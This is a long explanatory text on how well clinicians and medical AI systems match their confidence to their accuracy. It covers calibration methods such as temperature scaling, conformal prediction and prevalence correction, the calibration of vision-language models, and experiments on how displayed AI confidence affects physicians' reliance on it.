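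The fitted curve can also be used to correct a reader's probabilities. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) did this with similar judgements of blood cells. Calibration changed considerably, but average accuracy fell only slightly, from 68.7% to 68.2%.

### How many cases an estimate needs

The ten cases here illustrate the arithmetic, but they are far too few to judge a radiologist. If the biopsy had found no cancer in one of the two women given 60%, the confidence gap would have grown from 4 points to 14, yet the ECE would have improved, falling from 20 points to 14.

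ECE also makes readers look miscalibrated when its bins contain few cases. In a bin of two mammograms, the observed share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated reader who says 60% will appear to be at least 10 points off.

Hegeman and colleagues note that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgements. If a clinician is right 80% of the time, her accuracy measured over 100 cases has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a 4-point gap between her confidence and her accuracy could easily be chance. A set of 100 ordinary screening mammograms would contain only about one cancer, so the set has to include extra cancer cases.

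Few clinicians will read hundreds of test cases to measure how well their confidence matches their accuracy. A hospital that can't get 100 readings from each clinician can still estimate the average for a department, but should be cautious about scoring individuals.

### How well clinicians' confidence tracks their accuracy

Berner and Graber (2008) reviewed the literature in *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* and argued that physicians generally underestimate how likely they are to be wrong. According to HealthDay's *Doctors overestimate ability to make right diagnosis*, one reason for their concern is that most diagnostic errors occur when doctors do not feel unsure, since unsure doctors are more likely to ask a specialist.

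In a later experiment, 118 American internists diagnosed four written cases. They got 55.3% of the easier ones right and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 to 6.4. The more confident they were, the fewer additional tests they requested, so their overconfidence also made them less likely to discover a mistake.

Image readers show a similar pattern, though usually a milder one. *Family medicine residents' skill levels in emergency chest X-ray interpretation* reports accuracy and confidence for ten X-rays:

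| | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All readers | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| Family medicine residents | 58.0% | 63.9% |
| Radiology residents | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Air in the centre of the chest (pneumomediastinum) | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Pneumonia in the left lower lobe | 51.8% | 63.6% |
| Normal X-ray | 83.8% | 63.1% |
| COVID-19 pneumonia | 89.1% | 70.0% |

Readers were about as confident on the pneumonia case, which nearly half of them got wrong, as on the normal X-ray, which most got right. The overall gap of under 5 points doesn't show this mismatch. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* found it outside medicine too.

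The radiology residents were slightly underconfident. This fits with a review for radiology training, *Improving the relationship between confidence and competence*, which concludes that overconfidence is more common at lower levels of competence. Dentists' and dental students' confidence matched their accuracy less well. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, only 35% answered the hardest case correctly, but their average confidence in it was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the case that 70% got right.

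Specialists' confidence can still be very informative about their accuracy. In *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors*, two radiologists judged MRI scans and said how sure they were. They were right in 25 of the 26 readings they felt sure about, and in 49 of the other 74. A display could therefore draw attention to the AI mainly when the radiologist is unsure.

Such a display would fail if clinicians were highly confident in their dangerous errors. *AI calls the bluff* offers weak evidence of this problem. One radiologist sorted breast images into benign lesions and an aggressive type of cancer, and was least confident when calling a benign lesion malignant. But the radiologist's average confidence was slightly higher for missed cancers (3.27) than for correctly identified benign lesions (3.14). With only about 15 missed cancers, the difference may be due to chance,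 but an evaluator should check confidence separately for missed disease and false alarms.

### Who gains from the AI

If poor calibration leads clinicians to misuse AI, better calibrated clinicians should gain more from it. Martin tested this with the 227 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment, whose average accuracy rose by only 0.52 percentage points with the AI.

Martin measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy and confidence gap, then estimated how both related to the gain from AI. One bad reading could have distorted this comparison by both lowering a radiologist's unaided accuracy and inflating the apparent gain. For each patient, Martin therefore measured the radiologist's accuracy and confidence gap using only that radiologist's other patients.

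Less accurate radiologists gained more, as expected, since they had more errors to correct. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less than equally calibrated peers. At the same accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. By these estimates, a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above in calibration would gain about 1.7 points, while a radiologist one above in accuracy and one below in calibration would lose about 0.7.

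Calibration is linked to the gain only when the analysis also includes accuracy. On its own, calibration had no relationship with the gain (−0.01 points, p = 0.96), probably because well-calibrated radiologists also tended to be accurate and so had less to gain. Martin's coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between calibration and accuracy, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The result is also fragile. Martin ran 15 variations on the main analysis, and the link with calibration was no longer statistically significant in nine of them. These are some of the variations:

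| Analysis | Extra gain per standard deviation of better calibration | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.49 points | 0.026 |
| Only radiologists who read the same cases with and without AI | 0.52 | 0.013 |
| Equal weight for every radiologist | 0.50 | 0.054 |
| Only the 159 radiologists who never saw a case twice | 0.48 | 0.174 |
| Only readings without the clinical history | 0.64 | 0.063 |
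| Only readings with the clinical history | 0.26 | 0.239 |
| ECE with ten bins instead of the confidence gap | 0.36 | 0.238 |

Several of these analyses use less data, so it is unsurprising that some results lost significance, and all the estimates are in the same direction. The ECE result is more worrying because it uses all 227 radiologists. It suggests the finding depends partly on how one measures calibration. The link with accuracy was more robust, losing significance in only three of the 15 analyses.

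Even a robust link between radiologists' calibration and how well they use AI would not show that improving their calibration would help them use it, because calibration was not randomly assigned. Radiologists whose confidence closely matches their accuracy may also be more careful or more used to thinking in probabilities, and either habit could help them interpret the AI's percentages.

Martin was following up the experiment with laypeople that he had co-authored with Caplin and colleagues. They asked 732 people recruited online to judge whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. For half the photographs, 493 randomly chosen participants also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the person was over 21. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

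| | Radiologists (Martin) | Members of the public (Caplin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 90.1% | 65.5% |
| Average gain from AI | 0.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Change in gain per standard deviation of higher accuracy | −0.69 | −2.16 |
| Change in gain per standard deviation of better calibration | +0.49 | +1.35 |

The same pattern appears on a much larger scale. Most participants (79.5%) were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. With the AI's help, 68% still did worse than they would have by copying its answer every time.

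In the lay experiment's control group, which never saw the AI, calibration did not predict accuracy once Caplin and colleagues accounted for ability, so good calibration was probably not just a sign of hidden skill. But they randomised access to the AI, not calibration, so the same caution about cause applies.

They found that overconfident people were prone to under-reliance and did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was right. Underconfident people were prone to automation bias and did relatively worse on those where it was wrong. An evaluator should therefore record whether each clinician is overconfident or underconfident, since a warning about AI errors could make an overconfident clinician even less willing to accept correct advice.

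### Confidence after seeing the AI's result

AI support may change clinicians' confidence, and whether that helps depends on which diagnoses they become more confident about. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, found an encouraging change among 11 radiologists. Each looked at 100 brain scans made without contrast dye and predicted whether a tumour would light up if the patient received the dye. They answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Later that week they read the scans again, this time with the AI's prediction.

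Their accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.3%, still short of the AI's own 82.4%. The correlation between confidence and accuracy doubled from 0.17 to 0.33, but that average includes the AI as a twelfth reader, which the researchers also tested with and without the radiologists' input. Other results cover the radiologists alone:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence when right | 7.09 | 7.61 |
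| Average confidence when wrong | 6.39 | 6.12 |
| Extra accuracy for each extra point of confidence | 5.1 points | 10.5 points |

If a rating of 7 means 70% sure, accuracy would ideally rise by 10 percentage points with each extra point of confidence. Without the AI, the radiologists' accuracy rose by only 5. The confidence gap would have missed this problem, because their average confidence on that scale was 69%, almost exactly their accuracy.

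The AI may have helped because radiologists had good reason to be more confident when a fairly accurate second opinion agreed with theirs and less confident when it didn't. But they always read the scans without the AI first, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing them a second time.

Results from trainees are less reassuring. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents assessed 223 breasts on mammograms, using the standard BI-RADS categories from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). Four weeks later, they saw the same images with the AI's findings and their own first answers, and could revise both the category and their confidence.

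The residents changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with high confidence, 4 or 5 out of 5, grew from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents did get better at recognising breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for category 4 or 5, identifying 82.3% of them, up from 72.0%.

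In 325 readings, residents changed their confidence but not the category. In 83% of these, they said they trusted the AI over their initial judgement, even though they had kept that judgement. They said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked in only 5.5%. Most of them seem to have taken the AI's result as reassurance without finding anything new in the image. That would be reasonable if their confidence rose mainly on correct readings, but Cîrlig and colleagues report only how often it rose, not whether it rose more when the residents agreed with the experts.

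The experiment also can't show how much of the increase in confidence the AI caused, because no group reread the mammograms without it. People may feel surer because they have looked again or have more information. In the soft-tissue study, the two radiologists felt sure in 26% of readings with basic MRI scans and in 39% once they also had scans with contrast dye. Adding a machine-learning score raised the figure only to 42%.

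## Making the model's confidence accurate enough to display

An evaluator can plot an AI system's calibration in the same way as a clinician's. The AI's confidence is easier to correct because software can adjust the score before anyone sees it. The right adjustment depends on how the system produced the score and how the hospital's patients differ from those whose images were used in development.

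### Where the number comes from

Most image classifiers are neural networks that produce a raw score, called a logit, for each possible diagnosis. The softmax function turns these scores into percentages. It raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of the results. With two diagnoses, the difference between the logits is the log-odds. A log-odds of 3 becomes 1/(1 + *e*⁻³), or 95%.

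A network's percentages add up to 100%, but this does not ensure that 95% of the diagnoses it gives with 95% confidence are correct. Training rewards the network for giving the correct label a high probability. Even after it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, raising that probability from 95% to 99.9% still increases the reward. The network is right less often on new images, but its percentages remain extreme.

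In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on everyday photographs in 100 categories. The modern network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the old one. Calibration also got worse as they made networks deeper or wider.

Confidence can also come from agreement between several answers. A developer can train several networks separately, as an ensemble, and average their probabilities. Software can also ask a text-writing model the same question 20 times. If 17 of the answers are "pneumonia", the confidence is 85%. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Networks trained on the same images may share the same mistakes, and a single model can repeat one wrong answer 20 times.

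A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, can also state its confidence in words, such as "90% sure". The model generates that number the same way as the rest of its answer, by predicting which text is likely to come next. The number may therefore reflect how people usually write about diagnoses more than the model's chance of being right.

Software can instead read the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) points out that these are probabilities of the next piece of text, not of the diagnosis. For example, "pneumonia" and "lung infection" might each get 40%, although both describe the same problem.

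### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling, which has four steps:

1. The developer sets aside labelled images that the network did not see in training. These form the calibration set.
2. The developer divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature *T*, and recalculates the percentages. The network itself stays unchanged.
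3. The developer finds the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration set. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the correct diagnosis.
4. The software uses that temperature for every new image.

Suppose a network gives a log-odds of 3 to its chosen diagnosis on 100 calibration images, but is right on only 82 of them.

| Temperature | Log-odds after scaling | Displayed confidence | Cross-entropy |
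|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 3 | 95% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 0.49 |

A temperature of 2 gives the lowest cross-entropy of the three and lowers the displayed confidence to match the network's accuracy. An underconfident network would need a temperature below 1.

Temperature scaling is older than modern neural networks. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), the statistician Cox used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. When there are only two possible diagnoses, temperature scaling is the linear-in-log-odds curve from the previous section with an intercept of zero and a slope of 1/*T*.

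Guo and colleagues popularized the method for neural networks. It cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3. A more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the error to 25.5 because it fitted the quirks of the calibration set. They tested photographs and text, not medical images, and their calibration and test images came from the same source. A hospital may therefore get a worse result with its own patients.

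A small calibration set can make temperature scaling fail too. If the network classifies every calibration image correctly, lowering the temperature toward zero keeps reducing the cross-entropy, so the fit pushes every displayed confidence toward 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by keeping the temperature at 1 or above.

When there are only two possible diagnoses, temperature scaling changes how certain each result looks but not the ranking of the cases. If one mammogram had a higher probability of cancer than another, it still does after scaling, so the AUC stays the same. The flat model from the first section, which gave 80% confidence to every call, would give every call the same confidence at any temperature. A hospital that flags cases above a fixed percentage has to recalculate its threshold, because a case that was at 95% may now be at 82%.

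With three or more possible diagnoses, temperature scaling preserves the order of diagnoses within each case but can change how cases rank by confidence. For example, the leading diagnosis might have 88% for one skin lesion, with a single rival at 12%, and 90% for another, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over six rivals. At a temperature of 2, the first falls to 73% and the second to 55%. Evaluators should therefore measure again, after scaling, how well confidence separates right from wrong answers.

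### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Software can show a set of possible diagnoses that includes the correct one in, say, 90% of cases, instead of attaching a percentage to one diagnosis. A method called conformal prediction can build such sets from almost any classifier.

In a simple version, the developer runs the classifier on 99 calibration images and notes the probability it gave to each correct diagnosis. For a 90% target, the tenth-lowest of these probabilities becomes the cut-off. If the cut-off is 15% and a new skin lesion gets 62% for an ordinary mole, 25% for melanoma and 8% for a benign keratosis, the set contains the mole and the melanoma. An uncertain classifier produces larger sets.

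The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, as long as the new patients come from the same population as the calibration set. But it is an average over many patients. For one patient, the chance that the set contains the correct diagnosis may be well above or below 90%, and the clinician can't tell which from the guarantee.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, illustrate this with invented figures. If 95% of patients are white and their sets contain the correct diagnosis 92% of the time, the overall rate can still exceed 90% when the rate for black patients is only 62%. They found a similar imbalance between diagnoses in a dataset of real skin images. The overall rate met its target, but the rate was above target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma and the other five conditions.

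The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, and a hospital normally uses only one. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured the effect on images of bowel tissue. With 10 calibration images and a 90% target, 19% of the calibration sets led to a true rate below 85%. With 200 images, this no longer happened.

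Prediction sets are less useful when there are only two diagnoses. The set can contain "benign", "malignant" or both, and a radiologist learns little from a set that contains both. A classifier could meet a 90% coverage target by returning both diagnoses for 90% of patients and a single wrong one for the rest.

### Correcting for prevalence

A well-calibrated confidence score can become badly wrong when the disease is rarer in the clinic than in the calibration set. Suppose a developer calibrates a skin-lesion classifier on 2,000 images, half of them malignant. The classifier assigns an 87% probability of malignancy to 100 of these images, and 87 of them are malignant. A clinic then uses it to screen 100,000 people, of whom 0.5% have a malignant lesion.

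| | Calibration set | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 1,000 | 500 |
| Benign lesions | 1,000 | 99,500 |
| Malignant lesions given 87% | 87 | about 44 |
| Benign lesions given 87% | 13 | about 1,294 |
| Share of lesions given 87% that are malignant | 87% | about 3% |

The classifier still gives a score of 87% to 8.7% of malignant lesions and 1.3% of benign ones. But there are now 199 benign lesions for every malignant one, so most lesions with this score are benign.

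The software can correct the number by replacing the old prior with the new one:

corrected log-odds = displayed log-odds − old prior log-odds + new prior log-odds.

A probability of 87% has log-odds of 1.90, the old prior of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the new prior of 0.5% has log-odds of −5.29. The adjusted log-odds are 1.90 − 0 − 5.29 = −3.39, which is a probability of about 3%.

Temperature scaling can't make this correction. Dividing 1.90 by any positive temperature leaves it positive, so the displayed number would never fall below 50%. The software has to add or subtract a constant.

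In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches on 30 medical image tasks. They calibrated each classifier, then made some diagnoses up to ten times as common as others in the test images. Temperature scaling alone did not keep the classifiers calibrated. Adding a constant and weighting the calibration images to match the new prevalence kept the calibration error close to zero, even when the estimate of that prevalence was slightly wrong. This method needs no new labelled images. The screening example's ratio of 199 to 1 is far outside the range they tested.

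The correction assumes that only prevalence differs between the two places, not the appearance of malignant or benign lesions. That may not be true if the calibration images came from a specialist clinic, where cancers may be more advanced and easier to recognise than those in screening.

Many developers seem to overlook prevalence. Godau and colleagues found 53 publications that used data from the same tasks, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for finding early cancer in the gullet, notes that a change in prevalence also affects the decision threshold and the measurement of performance.

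### New scanners and small groups of patients

A new scanner changes the images themselves, which a formula based on prevalence cannot correct for. Mehrtens and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue slides from three clinics and applied them to slides from two others. The prediction sets no longer met their guarantee. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics fixed the problem. The experiment tested prediction sets, but the accuracy of a single confidence percentage depends just as much on the calibration images resembling the new ones.

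A confidence score can be right on average but wrong for particular groups, even in the hospital where the developer calibrated it. Suppose the software gives each of 100 lesions an 80% chance of being malignant. Of these, 80 are on light skin, where 85% turn out to be malignant, and 20 are on dark skin, where 60% do. The overall share is 80%, so the usual calibration plot shows no error.

To find such errors, an evaluator has to plot each group separately, which takes many cases. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample needs about 4,000 patients to include 200 of them. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that methods designed to protect smaller groups often produce larger prediction sets, which are less informative. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) warns that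 prediction sets can fail systematically on difficult cases while meeting their overall target.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Some products show a score that isn't meant as a probability, like the 82 on the mammogram in the first section. A hospital that knows the outcomes of enough past cases can convert the score into a probability. It can group cases with similar scores and calculate the fraction that had cancer, or it can use Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to predict cancer from the score. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling also adds a constant.

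Real probabilities can still refer to different things. A radiologist who sees only "90%" next to a mammogram could easily mistake it for the risk of cancer when it is the software's confidence that there is no cancer.

Confidence scores for written reports are even harder to interpret. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes how to train vision-language models to attach a confidence score to a whole report or to each sentence. The training aims to match that score to a measure of correctness, such as similarity in meaning to a reference report. With the similarity measure, a perfectly calibrated score of 80% would mean an expected similarity of 0.8, not an 80% chance that the report has no errors.

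### How well vision-language models are calibrated

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on questions about medical images, including which organ a scan showed and whether it was abnormal. They asked each question 20 times and used the agreement between the answers as the model's confidence. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. These are four of them:

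| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The number after each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated, and neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the model about overconfidence reliably helped. Platt scaling worked much better, cutting the calibration error for the confidence that mid-sized models stated in words from 24 points to 4 on questions with fixed answers, and from 42 to 4 on open questions. A stricter measure, which puts equal numbers of cases in each bin, still showed errors of about 10 points.

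Platt scaling did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. On fixed-answer questions, the AUC for Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence was 0.60 before and after scaling, not far above the 0.50 expected by chance. To raise the AUC, Byun and colleagues added a second signal. They asked the model about the original image and a slightly altered copy, ten times each, and used the answers to estimate whether the model was relying on the image. Across all eight models, the AUC rose by about 0.05 on average. The gain was larger on open questions and inconsistent on fixed-answer questions.

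Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, retrained two models to state their confidence more accurately. They showed the models some questions with a black image in place of the real one, so that the models would learn to lower their confidence when the evidence was missing. These are the results for one of them, MedGemma-4B:

| Questions | Calibration error | AUC for right and wrong answers |
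|---|---|---|
| Average of three sets, before | 42 points | 0.55 |
| Average of three sets, after | 16 points | 0.69 |
| Hardest set, before | 66 points | 0.49 |
| Hardest set, after | 18 points | 0.51 |

On the hardest set, the model was right only 23% of the time. Its confidence came much closer to that figure but still didn't help identify which answers were right. On the easiest set, the retrained model separated right answers from wrong ones better than a rival method did, with an AUC of 0.93 compared with 0.69, even though its calibration error was 18 points and the rival's was only 5. The rival gave most answers a confidence close to the average accuracy, much like the flat model in the first section.

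A model's confidence can also be nearly the same from patient to patient. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked three cheaper commercial models to diagnose 318 cases from patients' photographs and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model's confidence in its first diagnosis averaged between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5. The models' confidence was almost unrelated to dermatologists' confidence on the same cases, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.18.

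At least one of three dermatologists had listed the same condition for 67% of the diagnoses that the best model rated 5 out of 5, and for 47% of those that the worst model rated 5 out of 5. The dermatologists also often disagreed with one another, and there were no biopsy results to settle who was right. The test did not include the companies' strongest models, so the result may not apply to them.

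Another approach, candidate scoring, avoids generated text. The model receives the image, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Tang and Chen trained the same underlying model to do this and to write its answers as text. For image classification, the calibration error was 8 points with candidate scoring and 26 with text. For identifying findings on chest X-rays, it was 1 point with candidate scoring and 30 with text. Accuracy was similar. But they had to reconstruct the text model's probabilities, and the candidate-scoring version received more detailed training, so the answer format may not explain all of the difference in calibration.

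Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, report a calibration error of 6.18% for another candidate-scoring model over 36,286 test questions. The model answered 62% of all the questions correctly, but 93% when counting only the 14% of questions about which it was most confident, so its confidence helped predict whether it was right. However, 92% of the questions concerned figures from the biomedical literature, so the calibration error could be much larger for skin lesions or chest X-rays than it was overall.

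The order of the options also affected the model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options, the model lost 9% of its correct answers on the literature figures and 13% on clinical cases with several images. Other answers changed from wrong to right, so overall accuracy fell only slightly. A clinician could therefore see a different diagnosis for the same patient because the software listed the options in a different order. The probabilities also add up to 100% across the listed options, even if the patient's real diagnosis is not among them.

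### Checks before a number appears on the screen

Before a hospital displays a confidence figure, its evaluators should check the following:

1. The developer can state exactly what the number refers to, such as the probability that a biopsy of this lesion would find cancer.
2. The evaluators test the final number, after all corrections, on local cases that nobody used for training or calibration. The test reflects the prevalence in the clinic, either through consecutive patients or by weighting the cases.
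3. Calibration holds across the range that clinicians will see. With 100 cases at 90%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. Low probabilities need more cases, because 100 cases at 3% should include only three patients with the disease, too few to distinguish 3% from 6%.
4. The number is clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the evaluators have checked missed disease and false alarms separately.
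5. Results are acceptable for each scanner and for each large enough group of patients. For smaller groups, the hospital records that it doesn't know.
6. Someone is responsible for repeating the test after a change of software, scanner or patient population, and has the authority to remove the number from the screen.

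## Choosing what form the displayed confidence takes

Once the AI's confidence is accurate enough to show, the designer still has to decide how to show it. Suppose a classifier gives a skin lesion a 62% chance of being an ordinary mole, 25% of being a melanoma, 8% of being a benign keratosis and 5% of being something else. A dermatologist could see that output in at least six forms:

| Form | What the dermatologist sees | What is missing |
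|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Mole" | Any sign of doubt |
| Percentage | "Mole, 62%" | The main alternative, a melanoma |
| Verbal grade | "Mole, moderate confidence" | How likely "moderate" is |
| Traffic light | "Mole", with an orange light | How close the case is to red or green |
| Ranked list | Mole 62%, melanoma 25%, keratosis 8% | Very little, but it takes longer to read |
| Similar cases | Ten similar lesions with known diagnoses: six moles, three melanomas, one keratosis | Whether they resemble this lesion in the ways that matter |

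The bare label and the percentage both suggest leaving the lesion alone. The ranked list shows a 25% chance of melanoma, high enough that most dermatologists would want to biopsy the lesion. The 62% is correct, but it is the probability of the most likely diagnosis, and the decision to biopsy depends on the probability of the most dangerous one. The display could show "Chance of melanoma: 25%" instead without taking up more space.

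Verbal grades and traffic lights also need cut-offs. If orange covers 50% to 90%, a case at 51% looks the same as one at 89%. That matters less if the cut-offs fall where the clinician should change what she does. The graded model in the first section gave only four probabilities: 98%, 62%, 38% and 2%. With a light that was green for 98% and 2% and orange for 62% and 38%, the radiologist would have known exactly when to trust her own reading. Real scores are spread over the whole scale, so a light usually discards some useful information.

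### Early experiments

Displayed confidence can change when people follow an AI without improving their final answers. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, made their own prediction, and then chose between that prediction and the AI's. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

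Participants who did not see the AI's confidence figure followed the AI about equally often at all confidence levels. Those who saw it followed the AI much more often when its confidence was above 80%. The effect was similar for participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it. Designers would hope for this behaviour, but final accuracy did not improve.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both the participants and the AI. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change. When it was unsure, their own predictions were no better, and people were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, averaging 65% to the AI's 75%. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a small gain.

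In the first section, the radiologist gained from the graded model only because the images that were hard for the model were no harder for her. Before building a display, a hospital can sort its clinicians' unaided readings by the AI's confidence to check whether the same is true of them. If the clinicians are less accurate than the AI even on the cases where it is least confident, showing its confidence will probably not make the pair more accurate than the AI alone.

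Tschandl and colleagues compared several forms of output in a 2020 experiment on skin lesions. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review, lists them as a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy, and images of similar lesions. The probabilities for each diagnosis helped clinicians more than the similar images did. One likely reason is that clinicians had to name the diagnosis, and a single probability of malignancy can't distinguish a mole from a keratosis. But a detailed list of probabilities looks just as precise when the AI is wrong, and when Tschandl and colleagues tested a deliberately faulty AI, it misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

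Later work found the same problem with another cue. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered text questions alone and then with a language model, an AI system that writes text. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model cited sources, and the physicians judged whether each one supported its answer. These were their two reliance rates:

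| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 92% | 35% |

In the average mix of disputed cases from the second section, these rates would give the physicians 19.1 right answers out of 34 without a supporting source and 20.7 with one, still slightly below the 21 they would get by always following the AI. The physicians may also have found some sources convincing because they already believed the answer, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

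### A benchmark figure and a traffic light

A warning that appears mainly on doubtful results should work better than a cue that raises trust in every result. Researchers in Lahore tested such a warning after an earlier trial in Pakistan had shown that wrong AI advice could make physicians' diagnoses worse. In the earlier trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group's reasoning scores were 14.0 percentage points lower than the other group's (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

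In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a confidence rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered the physician's whole diagnostic reasoning, including the alternatives considered, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

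According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light worked as follows:

1. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software averaged the three ratings.
3. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

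If the benchmark accuracy is 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% turn the light red, because the one low rating brings the average down to 75%. The raters were not fully independent of the adviser, because GPT-5.1 also appears to have written the recommendations.

The trial can't show which part of the display helped, because the treatment group saw both the benchmark figure and the light, and the control group saw neither. The benchmark figure may have made physicians more careful with all six cases, while the light may have drawn their attention to the three flawed ones. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed two more groups, one with only the benchmark figure and one with only the light. Even then, they couldn't have told whether the light's colour added anything to the numerical rating shown with it.

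The planted errors probably made the light look more useful than it would be in practice. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so there were many errors to catch, and the rating models had not made those errors themselves. A model may detect an error that someone else has planted in a recommendation, but it may well miss a mistake of its own. The overall score also combines flawed and sound recommendations. A light that helped physicians reject errors could also have led them to reject some good advice.

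Neither trial had physicians read images. An imaging version of the display could use several classifiers and turn red when they disagreed, but it would not flag errors that all of them shared.

### Making the AI look surer than it is

The displays described so far aim to show the AI's reliability as accurately as possible. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked whether people would do better with a distorted confidence number. If people give good advice too little weight, the display could exaggerate the AI's confidence to compensate.

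The experiments used four tasks that members of the public could do: dating paintings, recognising cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Participants answered on a slider, saw the advice marked on the same slider, and could then move their answer. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

The researchers first used data from 246 people to model whether someone would react to a piece of advice and how far they would move. They then searched for the distortion that the model predicted would give the best final answers. The distortion never changed which answer the advice favoured, only how sure it looked:

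displayed log-odds = *α* × original log-odds + *β*,

where the log-odds refer to the favoured answer. Temperature scaling also multiplies the log-odds, but it has no *β*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. Even advice barely better than a coin toss appears as 73%. The best-fitting curve had a large *β*, which suggests that people largely ignored advice unless it looked fairly confident.

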